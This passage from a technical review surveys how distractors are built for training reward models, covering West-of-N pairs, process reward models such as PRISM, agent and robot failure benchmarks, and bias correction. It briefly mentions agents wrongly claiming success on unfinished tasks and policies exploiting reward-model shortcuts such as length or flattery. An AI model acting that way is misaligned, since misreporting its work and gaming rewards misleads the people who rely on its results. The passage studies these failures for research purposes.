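Pace and colleagues also used each Reddit reward model to choose one of 64 summaries, and compared that choice with a single summary from the policy. A judge trained on held-out human preferences favoured the chosen summary 85.2% of the time when the reward model was trained on half the human data, and 90.4% when West-of-N pairs were added. After PPO, the policy's win rate was 82.2% without the added pairs and 85.1% with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the differences were smaller, at about 2 points in both tests, and could be due to chance because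 each test used only about 1,000 prompts.

The choice of distractor made a large difference on the Reddit data.

| Pairs added to half the human data | Accuracy | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst samples | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues attribute the harm at N = 2 to wrong labels. In the simple model, though, labels are right 91% of the time when the best of 64 samples is paired with a random one, far more often than at N = 2, yet those pairs lowered accuracy even more. Unless the larger drop is due to chance, wrong labels don't fully explain the harm.

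### On-policy distractors

Pace and colleagues' other explanation is that the policy wrote the new responses itself. The human-labelled summaries came from other models, and the policy was orders of magnitude less likely to write them than the West-of-N responses. Dropping the new pairs that the policy was least likely to write also made the reward model better at picking the best of 64 responses.

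A second round supports this explanation. Pace and colleagues sampled new pairs from the policy after reinforcement learning, using the first West-of-N reward model as the base. Accuracy on the Reddit preferences fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, but the best-of-64 win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 75.0% to 80.8%. The rate from the other judge rose only from 90.4% to 91.2%, which is too little to interpret because Pace and colleagues report both 85.2% and 86.1% for the same baseline. A reward model can evidently improve at ranking the policy's summaries while getting worse at ranking other models' summaries.

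*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem without new pairs. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the paper's method gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to generate, and retrains the reward model after every few updates. This improved policies for summarisation and chat. Calculating the weights requires the starting policy's probability for every response, which a developer often can't compute for data from other sources.

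Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, make new pairs without ranking any samples. After each policy update, the new policy's response becomes the chosen one and the old policy's response becomes the distractor. The log ratio gives a reason for caution here. An ideal update multiplies the old policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the current reward, so the best reward for these pairs is

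log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] + c(x) = r(x, y)/β + c′(x)

This is the current reward on a different scale, so the reward model can learn something new from the pairs only where the actual update differs from the ideal one. Shi and colleagues also drop pairs in which the old response scores higher by more than one standard deviation, which removes the clearest disagreements with the current reward.

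Two updates, with the reward model retrained in between, still raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues also used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from each update, so retraining the reward model may not explain the whole lead over DPO.

On-policy data do not always help. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that training Phi-2, a small language model, with DPO on its own samples made it worse. The paper argues that the quality and diversity of the responses matter, in addition to their source.

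### Conflicting results with RLCD pairs

RLCD pairs, which come from contrasting prompts, lowered accuracy on Reddit summaries by 2.1 points in the West-of-N experiments. But on the same dataset, Shen and colleagues found that adding RLCD pairs to the human data raised accuracy for all four reward models, while adding West-of-N pairs changed it by no more than 0.4 points.

| | Pace and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
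|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the RLCD pairs | PaLM 2 Bison | PaLM 2-L |
| Contrast between the prompts | One adjective, such as "coherent" or "incoherent" | A guideline on coherence, accuracy and coverage |
| Reward models | T5-XXL | Gemini-Nano-1 and 2, PaLM 2-XXS, Gemma 2B |
| Human pairs in the mixture | Half the dataset | The whole dataset |
| Synthetic share of the mixture | About 50% | 30 to 50% |
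| Accuracy with RLCD pairs alone | 60.3% | 64.5 to 73.8% |
| Accuracy with human pairs alone | 70.9% | 70.7 to 80.5% |
| Change from adding RLCD pairs | −2.1 points | +0.8 to +2.0 points |

The mixtures are too similar to explain the conflict. With RLCD pairs alone, accuracy was nearly 11 points lower than with human data for Pace and colleagues but only 4 to 7 points lower for Shen and colleagues, whose pairs were therefore probably better. The prompts may explain the difference. Pace and colleagues used adjectives such as "nonsensical" and "untrue", and a nonsensical summary is much easier to reject than the flawed but sensible ones in the human data. The longer guideline used by Shen and colleagues describes several specific ways a summary can fail. Their stronger generator may also have followed its instructions better.

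Pace and colleagues suggest that RLCD pairs do badly because they are off-policy. But Shen and colleagues' pairs were also off-policy, since PaLM 2-L wrote all of them, and they did no harm. West-of-N may have failed in Shen and colleagues' experiments because its candidates came from PaLM 2-L rather than from the policy.

Shen and colleagues' gains may also be partly due to chance. They appear to have measured accuracy on 256 test pairs. If so, the gains for Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS are only two more correct answers each. Pace and colleagues report a larger loss, but it comes from one reward model and one set of prompts. Neither group tested the other's pairs, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

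The harmlessness result also suggests that the particular pairs matter. For that task, Pace and colleagues used the pairs that RLCD's developers had released, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points. But the reward model did not clearly get better at selecting responses. When it chose the best of 64, the win rate fell by 1.0 points according to the judge trained on human preferences and rose by 1.0 according to GPT-4.

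### How N changes the learned reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a reward model learns from such pairs. Suppose first that the chosen response is the best of N samples and the distractor is the worst of N separate samples. Let F be the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that are worse than y. If each individual response is rare, y is the best of N with a probability proportional to π(y|x)F^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples all have to be worse. It is the worst of N with a probability proportional to π(y|x)(1 − F)^(N−1). The policy's own probability cancels in the log ratio, leaving

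r(x, y) = (N − 1) log[F/(1 − F)] + c(x)

The reward depends only on how the response ranks among the policy's other responses. This is an advantage over using pairs from two different models, where stylistic differences between the models directly affect the reward. In practice, however, the base model does the ranking. If it prefers long answers, F partly measures length, and the new reward model learns that preference too.

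The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 2.2(N − 1), which is 2.2 for N = 2 and 138 for N = 64. No real reward model reaches a margin of 138, but when margins are wide, small errors in the scores rarely reverse a ranking. The drawback of a large N is that nearly every pair compares an excellent response with a terrible one, and hardly any compares two middling ones.

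West-of-N takes both responses from the same N samples. A perfect judge would always prefer the better one, so the best-fitting margins are infinite, as with any noiseless labels. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the scores have a fixed limit, the fitted reward approaches the reward given by the formula as N grows.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating a Skywork reward model's ranking as the truth. A new reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but the smaller set required sampling twice as many responses. The labels were correct by definition, so a larger N has a benefit beyond removing wrong labels. On artificial data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points, though they saw no such reversal with real text. They recommend a large N when labels are expensive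 and a small N when they are cheap.

Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, but the two methods did about equally well when there were many. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the policy's samples fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues sampled more responses from around the 15th percentile of quality and fell when they sampled more from around the 85th.

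### Why the lowest-scoring sample can be a poor distractor

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied which ranks of response to pair for DPO, using an existing reward model to score the samples. When each pair consisted of the best and worst samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20. It fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

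To find a better rank, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They picked the responses closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest and lowest, and trained four models on each of the 21 pairings. The best distractor was usually the response at μ − 2σ. With 200 samples, pairing it with the response at μ + 2σ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual method with five samples. The next table shows results for the same model with 400 samples, where the chosen response is always the highest-scoring one.

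| Distractor | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the response at μ − 2σ is about the ninth lowest of 400. Using that response instead of the lowest adds 7 points, and any rank from there to the average does almost as well. The exact rank therefore matters less than avoiding the very bottom and the top.

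Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to the gap between the extreme scores, which grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n) for n samples and, they argue, saturates the loss. This explanation is unconvincing because the DPO loss depends on the policy's probabilities, not on the scores used to select the pair. Their more helpful observation is that the best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policy, which suggests that the policy learned an easy way to distinguish the two responses. The worst of 400 samples is probably a failed response, such as one that repeats itself. The policy rarely generates such responses, so learning to avoid them improves it little.

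Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to take the worst of five random samples as the distractor and the best of all the samples as the chosen response. The worst of five averages about μ − 1.2σ, not μ − 2σ, but according to the table this should hardly matter. With this rule, more sampling generally helped all four models, up to 100 or 200 samples per prompt. The benefit may not justify the extra sampling, since they cite an earlier DPO result of 48.2% for the same Llama model with only five samples, less than a point below their best result in the table.

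*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that even the best and worst of six samples can be too far apart for DPO, which in several cases worked better with two randomly picked responses ranked by a reward model. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite with a similar number of samples. Using the best and worst of five gave a win rate of 45.2%, compared with 31.9% when only two were sampled.

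These findings may not carry over to separate reward models. In West-of-N, the reward model kept improving as the number of samples rose to 64, with the lowest-ranked response as the distractor. However, half of the training pairs were human-labelled, and those pairs supply the comparisons between middling responses that best-and-worst pairs lack.

### Synthetic pairs without text

Tao and colleagues generate synthetic responses as vectors instead of text. Their method, LENS, starts with a small preference dataset and takes each response's vector from the last layer of a language model. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to reduce each vector to as few as 16 numbers. LENS adds random noise to the compressed versions and expands them into new vectors, which keep the label of the original response. A small network then learns to score the vectors.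 Tao and colleagues expanded a set of 1,000 human-labelled pairs eightfold and used the resulting reward model to choose among 16 responses. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless prompts, the chosen responses averaged 2.20 when scored by a stronger reward model, compared with 1.43 without synthetic data and 1.93 for the best method that generated text. Generating the vectors was also 18 times faster than generating text. Adding noise directly to the original vectors hardly helped. Pushing chosen responses and distractors far apart during compression didn't help either, probably because the pairs became too easy. Developers can't read these distractors, so false negatives are harder to find than in text.

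## Distractors for reasoning steps and agent tasks

West-of-N uses a model to judge which sampled response is worse. For mathematics and code, a program can often do this instead, by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests. A response that fails the check is almost certainly worse than one that passes, so false negatives become rarer. Some remain, because checkers make mistakes and wrong steps can lead to a correct answer.

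### What a check confirms

A checker can reject a correct answer merely because its format differs from the answer key's. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the errors of a rule-based checker on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the key had the equivalent fraction 448/15625. Each rejected correct answer would enter preference data as a distractor. If the model had solved 400 of the 500 problems, the checker would have rejected 152 answers, about a third of them correct. As the policy improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so false negatives make up a larger share of the distractors. A language model used as the checker rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, which could become chosen responses.

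Even a perfect answer checker does not check the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways for a flawed solution to end correctly. A solution may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|, or it may jump from a few confused lines to the right answer without deriving it, which the paper calls a miracle step. If such a solution is the chosen response and the distractor reasons correctly until a slip in the last line, a developer who wants valid reasoning would have a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that whether a lucky answer counts as an error depends on what the developer intends to reward.

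A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the prompt and the steps before it, instead of giving the whole response one score. Its distractors are wrong steps, and labelling them requires a rule for steps that build on earlier mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking, counts such steps as wrong even if their arithmetic is correct.

### One wrong step made in different ways

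A shop takes 25% off notebooks that normally cost £12 each. Mia buys three and pays with a £50 note. How much change does she get? A solution begins "The discount is £3, so each notebook costs £9." The correct next step is "Three notebooks cost 3 × 9 = £27", which leads to the answer, £23.

| Distractor | Wrong next step | How a reward model can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from another problem | The third angle is 180 − 115 = 65°. | The subject is different |
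| Edited, one number changed | Three notebooks cost 3 × 9 = £28. | The multiplication is false |
| Sampled from a model | Three notebooks cost 3 × 12 = £36. | The price is now £9 |
| A later step of the same solution | Mia gets 50 − 27 = £23 in change. | No step has derived the £27 yet |

The reward model can reject the edited step by arithmetic alone, but it has to keep track of the discount to reject the sampled step. Continuing from the sampled step gives £14 in change, so an answer checker would confirm that the step is wrong. But if the model had written "At full price, three notebooks cost £36" and then taken off 25%, it would have reached the correct answer of £23. A developer therefore can't label a sampled step as wrong just because it differs from the reference solution.

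When a program edits steps by rule, the exact error it introduces is known. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic rules to make 20,000 training examples with corrupted logical steps, such as steps that confuse AND with OR or leave out a prerequisite. Its templates produced some errors far more often than others, so the final dataset caps the share of the most common ones.

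### PRISM uses a later step as the wrong next step

The last row of the table comes from PRISM, a training method meant to stop process reward models from accepting plausible wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of the correct steps in the PRMBench benchmark but also 69% of the wrong ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a common dataset of human-labelled steps, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the full solutions are, because one mistake makes a solution wrong.

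PRISM works as follows:

1. Pair correct and incorrect next steps that follow the same partial solution in PRM800K. This gives about 26,000 pairs.
2. For further pairs, take a later step from the same solution and use it as the distractor for the current position. The total grows to about 220,000 pairs with no new human labels.
3. Score every pair with the existing model and drop those in which the distractor scores higher.
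4. Train with the Bradley-Terry loss on the remaining pairs, from the widest margins to the narrowest.

Agrawal and colleagues say they didn't use other distractors because steps from other problems are often too easy, edits can leave traces, and steps written by a model need extra generation and checking. These reasons agree with much of the evidence on whole responses, but the experiments don't compare PRISM's distractors with any of the alternatives.

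The third step, a filter, makes the data easier than the method's aim suggests. It leaves 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs, and in 75,000 of these the existing model already scores the correct step at least 0.5 higher, out of a maximum margin of 1. Some of the dropped pairs are probably false negatives, in which the rejected step is also valid. For example, if a solution computes two areas and then adds them, either area can come first, so computing the second one is also a valid next step. But the filter also drops hard pairs with correct labels.

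| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 human-labelled pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Same pairs, easiest first | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs, each step judged separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs, easiest first (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The later stages reduced the acceptance of wrong steps by a further 13.5 points but raised the rejection of correct steps by 5.5 points. They hardly helped when the model was trained in the usual way, to label each step as right or wrong, instead of to compare two steps.

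The extra rejections may come from the reward model learning to penalize steps that look late in a solution. In every new pair, the distractor comes later in the solution than the chosen step. If a five-step solution supplies all possible pairs, its first step appears four times, always as the chosen step, and its last step appears four times, always as the distractor. A reward model could therefore rank all these pairs correctly by how late a step looks, without reading the solution so far, and would then score correct final steps too low. The results don't distinguish this shortcut from a general lowering of scores.

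On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, PRISM found more errors but also raised more false alarms. The combined F1 score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on school problems, but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on competition problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones

Agrawal and colleagues consider this trade worthwhile because they expect accepted mistakes to do more harm. Their argument uses a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are correct, α the share of wrong responses that the reward model accepts, and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. With enough samples, best-of-N can almost always pick an accepted response, and the probability that this response is correct approaches

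p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If α is zero, the limit is 1 for any β below 1, so rejecting correct responses only means the policy has to write more of them. If α is above zero, no amount of sampling brings the probability to 1.

If some wrong responses are accepted, however, rejecting correct ones also lowers the limit. For a policy that is right half the time, the step-level error rates from PRMBench give a limit of 58% before PRISM and 65% after it. The limit after PRISM would have been 67% if the share of correct steps rejected had stayed at 4.3%.

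*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a similar claim in reinforcement learning by adding controlled errors to an answer checker. Random errors only delayed training, as did consistently rejecting correct answers written in one format. When the checker accepted every response containing a certain keyword, training stalled or collapsed, depending on the keyword. Accepted mistakes are therefore most dangerous when they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

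PRISM's own results from training policies are mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with PRISM as the reward reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original process reward model. On MATH-500 the figures were 15.8% and 14.2%, but on olympiad problems the policy trained with PRISM scored a point lower. PRISM also improved best-of-N selection in mathematics and coding.

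### Wrong answers that help to label steps

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses wrong final answers to label reasoning steps for training a process reward model. The usual automatic method continues the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer, which requires generating a lot of text. Lee and colleagues instead measure how each step changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer and to some wrong ones.

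They first sample four wrong answers to each problem from the model. A prompt asks it to reuse the result of a mistaken step or, if it finds no mistake, to change the right answer by 1, 2 or 10%. On easy problems the model may keep answering correctly, and then a program swaps an operator or reverses a sign. For a question q, right answer A and wrong answers B₁ to B_M, the label for step s is

log[p(A|q, s) / p(A|q)] − (1/M) Σₘ log[p(Bₘ|q, s) / p(Bₘ|q)]

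The first term is the pointwise mutual information between the step and the right answer. The second subtracts the average of the same quantity for the wrong answers. Lee and colleagues average the result over four wordings of the prompt and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in the notebook problem the right answer is £23, with a probability of 0.5 before the step, and the only wrong answer is £14, with a probability of 0.1.

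| Step | Probability of £23 | Probability of £14 | First term only | Full label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three notebooks cost 3 × 9 = £27. | 0.8 | 0.02 | +0.47 | +2.08 |
| Three notebooks cost 3 × 12 = £36. | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.61 | −3.56 |
| The answer is a whole number of pounds. | 0.6 | 0.12 | +0.18 | 0 |

The third step makes both answers more likely by the same factor, so it gets no credit once the wrong answer enters the formula. In the experiments, a process reward model trained with only the first term ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The figure was 73% with only the wrong-answer term and 77% with both terms. Using one wrong answer per problem worked about as well as using four.

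The method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than labeling each step from eight continuations. The average ProcessBench score rose from 27.7 to 34.6. Accuracy on MATH-500 when choosing the best of eight solutions rose only from 45.4% to 48.2%, a difference of 14 problems out of 500 that could be due to chance. The full method also scored 50.4% in the test of its individual terms, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

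Lee and colleagues didn't compare sampled wrong answers with edited ones, so the fallback's effect is unknown. The label also can't detect a miracle step, which states the right answer without deriving it. Such a step makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely, so it gets a high label.

### Failed agent runs in Plan-RewardBench

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. A reward model for agents has to compare whole runs, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) collects failures in two ways. The first is to follow a good run up to some step and sample a different action there, which isolates a single mistake. The second is to let the agent run freely and keep the runs that fail. Free runs are more realistic but harder to analyse, because one mistake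 leads to others.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, combine natural and constructed failures in Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of runs. The pairs cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks for which the available tools are useless. The runs come from three sources:

- Natural runs (70%): several models attempt the same task with varying prompts and settings, which produces both good runs and mistakes.
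- Minimal edits (22%): a model takes one of the best runs and changes the agent's text to introduce a single fault, such as following a constraint that the user has since changed. The recorded tool calls and outputs stay the same.
- Rule-based damage (8%): a program drops a constraint, miscalculates a budget or makes the agent repeat a failed call without changing anything.

Wang and colleagues discard edits that change the user's request, contradict a tool's output by accident, or make the run recognisable by its length or format. They then check which run is better instead of assuming it from how the pair was made. Each run gets the median of three scores from 1 to 5, with a further review for disagreements, and the chosen run must score at least one point higher than the other. A separate judge then compares the two runs directly, and only pairs that it ranks the same way are kept. In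 an audit of 291 pairs, the agreement between two people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 1 is perfect.

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% over the seven parts of Plan-RewardBench, and the best reward model averaged 69.2%. In a small test on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, models with higher scores on Plan-RewardBench were also better at choosing among an agent's attempts. The agent, based on Qwen3-32B, attempted each task four times. Picking an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3, and always picking the best would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain, while those of a judge near chance on Plan-RewardBench scored 49.4.

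Wang and colleagues report accuracy by task type but not by distractor source, and they didn't train a reward model on the pairs. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether edited runs are harder to reject than natural ones, or more useful for training.

### Whether made-up failures resemble real ones

Minimal edits leave the tool outputs fixed, so an edited run can misreport a result but can't include what would have happened if the agent had called the wrong tool.

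Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, raise this objection for robots. Reward models for robots score videos of a robot carrying out an instruction, and developers often create failed examples for training by shuffling or altering videos of successes. Tian and colleagues argue that such videos lack the failures that matter most in practice, in which a robot's mistake changes the scene and the robot then acts on the changed scene. They compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot videos. Agreement was 72 to 77% for picking up and placing objects but only 52 to 62% for using tools. In one video, the scores kept rising while the robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid.

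Accuracy fell for all three models, but only one had trained on failures made by altering successes, so the comparison doesn't show that such training caused the drop. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues added examples of failures to the prompt of a GPT-5-based reward model. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the video raised it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. This shows that the model can use real failures, but the experiment compared the videos with text, not with artificial videos. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test.

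*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects real failures from agents that operate a computer. Its benchmark contains 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, and people labelled 57% of them as failed. Across 27 judges, the most common error was to accept an incomplete task as finished. The best judge was right on 69.7% of 284 difficult runs, many of which ended with the agent wrongly claiming success.

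Sun and colleagues then built a training set of nearly 100,000 judgements, deliberately including many real failures because open data contained few. They trained judges that read one run and return a verdict rather than a score for ranking.

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Difficult failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 59.9% | 98.9% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.0% | 86.6% | 57.6% |

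These gains are large, though part of the change comes from stricter verdicts. Sun and colleagues did not train a comparison group on artificial failures, so the result supports collecting real failures but does not show that artificial ones would have done worse. They also kept only labels on which strong judges agreed almost unanimously, which removes many of the least obvious failures.

Researchers usually justify made-up failures by saying that real ones are too scarce. *RoboReward* (2026) starts from robot datasets that consist mostly of successes and creates failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot didn't carry out, or by cutting the video off before the task is complete. *DenseReward* (2026) accepts the objection that such changes never show a physical failure, and instead disturbs a simulated robot so that it collides with something, drops an object or misses its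 grip. Good distractors can be scarce in text too. Wang and colleagues have only 51 pairs on refusing unsafe requests, because they found few good distractors and adding more would have meant including pairs with obvious flaws.

*FailureGen* (2026) combines real and artificial failures. It takes the robot's movements from recorded failures and uses a video model to generate videos of them in new scenes. Adding these videos to a failure detector's real training videos raised the number of failures it found from 28 to 33 out of 36, and its average precision from 0.41 to 0.51.

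*World Models Dream of Success* (2026), which studies models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions, comes closest to a fair comparison of real and artificial failures. It compares training on 140 real failures of a policy with training on 140 failures made by altering the actions of a successful run partway through, keeping the successful examples and the amount of training the same. Training on the altered runs made the model better at separating success from failure. A likely reason is that an altered run matches a success up to the moment of the change, whereas the real failures differed from the available successes from the first action. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that real failures are ineffective in general. The experiment also tested models that predict outcomes, which are not reward models.

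Realism and close matching are separate advantages, though people in the dispute tend to treat them as one. Real failures make a better test set because they include the mistakes that the reward model will have to judge. Altered successes make it easier for the model to learn which difference matters. None of these projects trained the same reward model on equal numbers of real and artificial failures and then tested it on real ones. The case for artificial failures is strongest for robots, because each real failure takes time and can damage equipment. For mathematics and code, developers can easily sample real failures and check them, so they need artificial ones mainly for problems that the policy almost always solves.

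## Length, style and other shortcuts, and what they do to a policy

A reward model can learn shortcuts, such as favouring longer responses, even from correctly labelled distractors, and a policy trained on its scores will then exploit those shortcuts.

### Five biases and their size

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly reward models favour length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote each result without the feature, and they compared the two rewrites. Since GPT-4o wrote both, traces of rewriting should not favour either one.

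Three people judged each pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority view as the human preference. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three language models used as judges. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. Lists caused much less disagreement (12.6%) because people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The judges picked the flattering answer 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less than that for the reward models. Although the reward models chose flattery about as often as people did overall, they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the individual flattery pairs.

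Some of these preferences have a visible source in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a log-odds margin of only 0.18. But a reward model always ranks the higher score first, so a margin of that size decides every comparison between otherwise equal responses. A slight imbalance in the labels can therefore become a consistent preference in best-of-N selection.

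### Distractors that remove a shortcut

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used distractors to correct the biases. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and paired this distractor with the original chosen response. In the log-ratio formula, these new pairs make the feature more common among distractors, which lowers its contribution to the reward. They fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

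| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models already liked lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so penalising these features moved the models away from human preferences. With 100 test pairs per feature, increases of this size could also be due to chance. Either way, a developer should find out how much people like a feature before adding distractors that contain it.

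The new pairs may also introduce a shortcut. GPT-4o rewrote the distractor but not the chosen response, so the reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing. The test can't detect this, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in every test pair. Constructed pairs don't remove every bias they target. The Skywork data already included the OffsetBias pairs, which Park and colleagues made to correct biases in judges, but reward models trained on those data still had the biases measured here.

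### When a model recognises who wrote the distractor

The most detailed study of this problem, *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, comes from document retrieval. A retriever turns a query and a document into vectors and scores the document by how similar the vectors are. Developers usually train it with a ranking loss like the one that Ma and Collins studied. The study compared training with 15 distractors per query from keyword search, 3 written by a language model, or both. The table gives ranking quality on four benchmarks, measured by NDCG@10, where 100 is perfect.

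| Distractors | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From search | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Model-written | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Both, with the paper's remedy | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

When a language model writes every distractor and none of the relevant documents, a retriever can reduce its loss just by recognising the language model's text. This doesn't help in the test, where all the documents come from the original collection.

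The paper identifies two ways model-written distractors fail, the first of which is vagueness. When the researchers grouped texts by similarity, 24% of the model-written distractors fell into clusters that contained no other kind of text. These distractors tended to give general background or drift off the topic. The better ones stayed close to the relevant document but named the wrong person, thing or time.

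The second failure is recognizing distractors by their source, which can happen even when their content is good. At the start of training, a model-written distractor had 1.3 times the gradient weight of one from search. Late in training, it had less than 0.5% of that weight because the retriever had learned to reject it easily.

According to the paper, the model-written distractors still do harm at this stage because their gradients remain large and point away from relevance. But the loss multiplies each distractor's gradient by its weight, and the weights are small by then, so large gradients are hard to explain unless they were measured before weighting. The harm more likely happens early, while the retriever is learning to recognise the source and the weights are still large.

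To address each of these failures, a language model first lists the separate requirements a document must meet to answer the query, such as naming the right enzyme or covering the right year. It then writes a distractor that violates exactly one of them, imitating the style of samples from the collection. This reduced the share of distractors in isolated clusters from 24% to 3%.

The other part adds a term to the training loss. A softmax turns the query's similarities to all its distractors into probabilities that sum to 1. If P is the total probability of the model-written distractors and H is the entropy of the probabilities among them, the term is

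−H + (P − share of distractors that are model-written)²

With 3 model-written distractors out of 18, the squared part is smallest when P is one-sixth. Similarity to the query is then less useful for telling whether a model wrote a distractor. H is highest when the model-written distractors all have the same similarity, although the paper describes the entropy part as spreading them over a range of similarities. The squared part is therefore probably the main reason similarity becomes less useful.

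On TriviaQA, better writing alone raised the mixture's score from 53.2 to 57.6, the extra term alone raised it to 57.1, and the two together raised it to 59.0. When all the distractors were model-written, the average over the four benchmarks was only 11.5 even with better writing.

Reward models can also learn to recognise the source of a response, as OpenAssistant's 99.94% accuracy on synthetic pairs suggests. A near-total collapse is less likely, because a reward model usually compares responses from one policy. A general penalty on model-written text lowers all their scores and changes the ranking only where some responses show the traits of such text more strongly.

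Writing distractors that violate one requirement should also work for preference data, and it closely resembles Crome's edits to a single quality. The extra loss term is harder to transfer because it needs several distractors from each source for every prompt. Developers of reward models can also have the same model write both the chosen response and the distractor, a simpler option that isn't available in retrieval.

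### DynaCF reduces the weight of suspicious pairs

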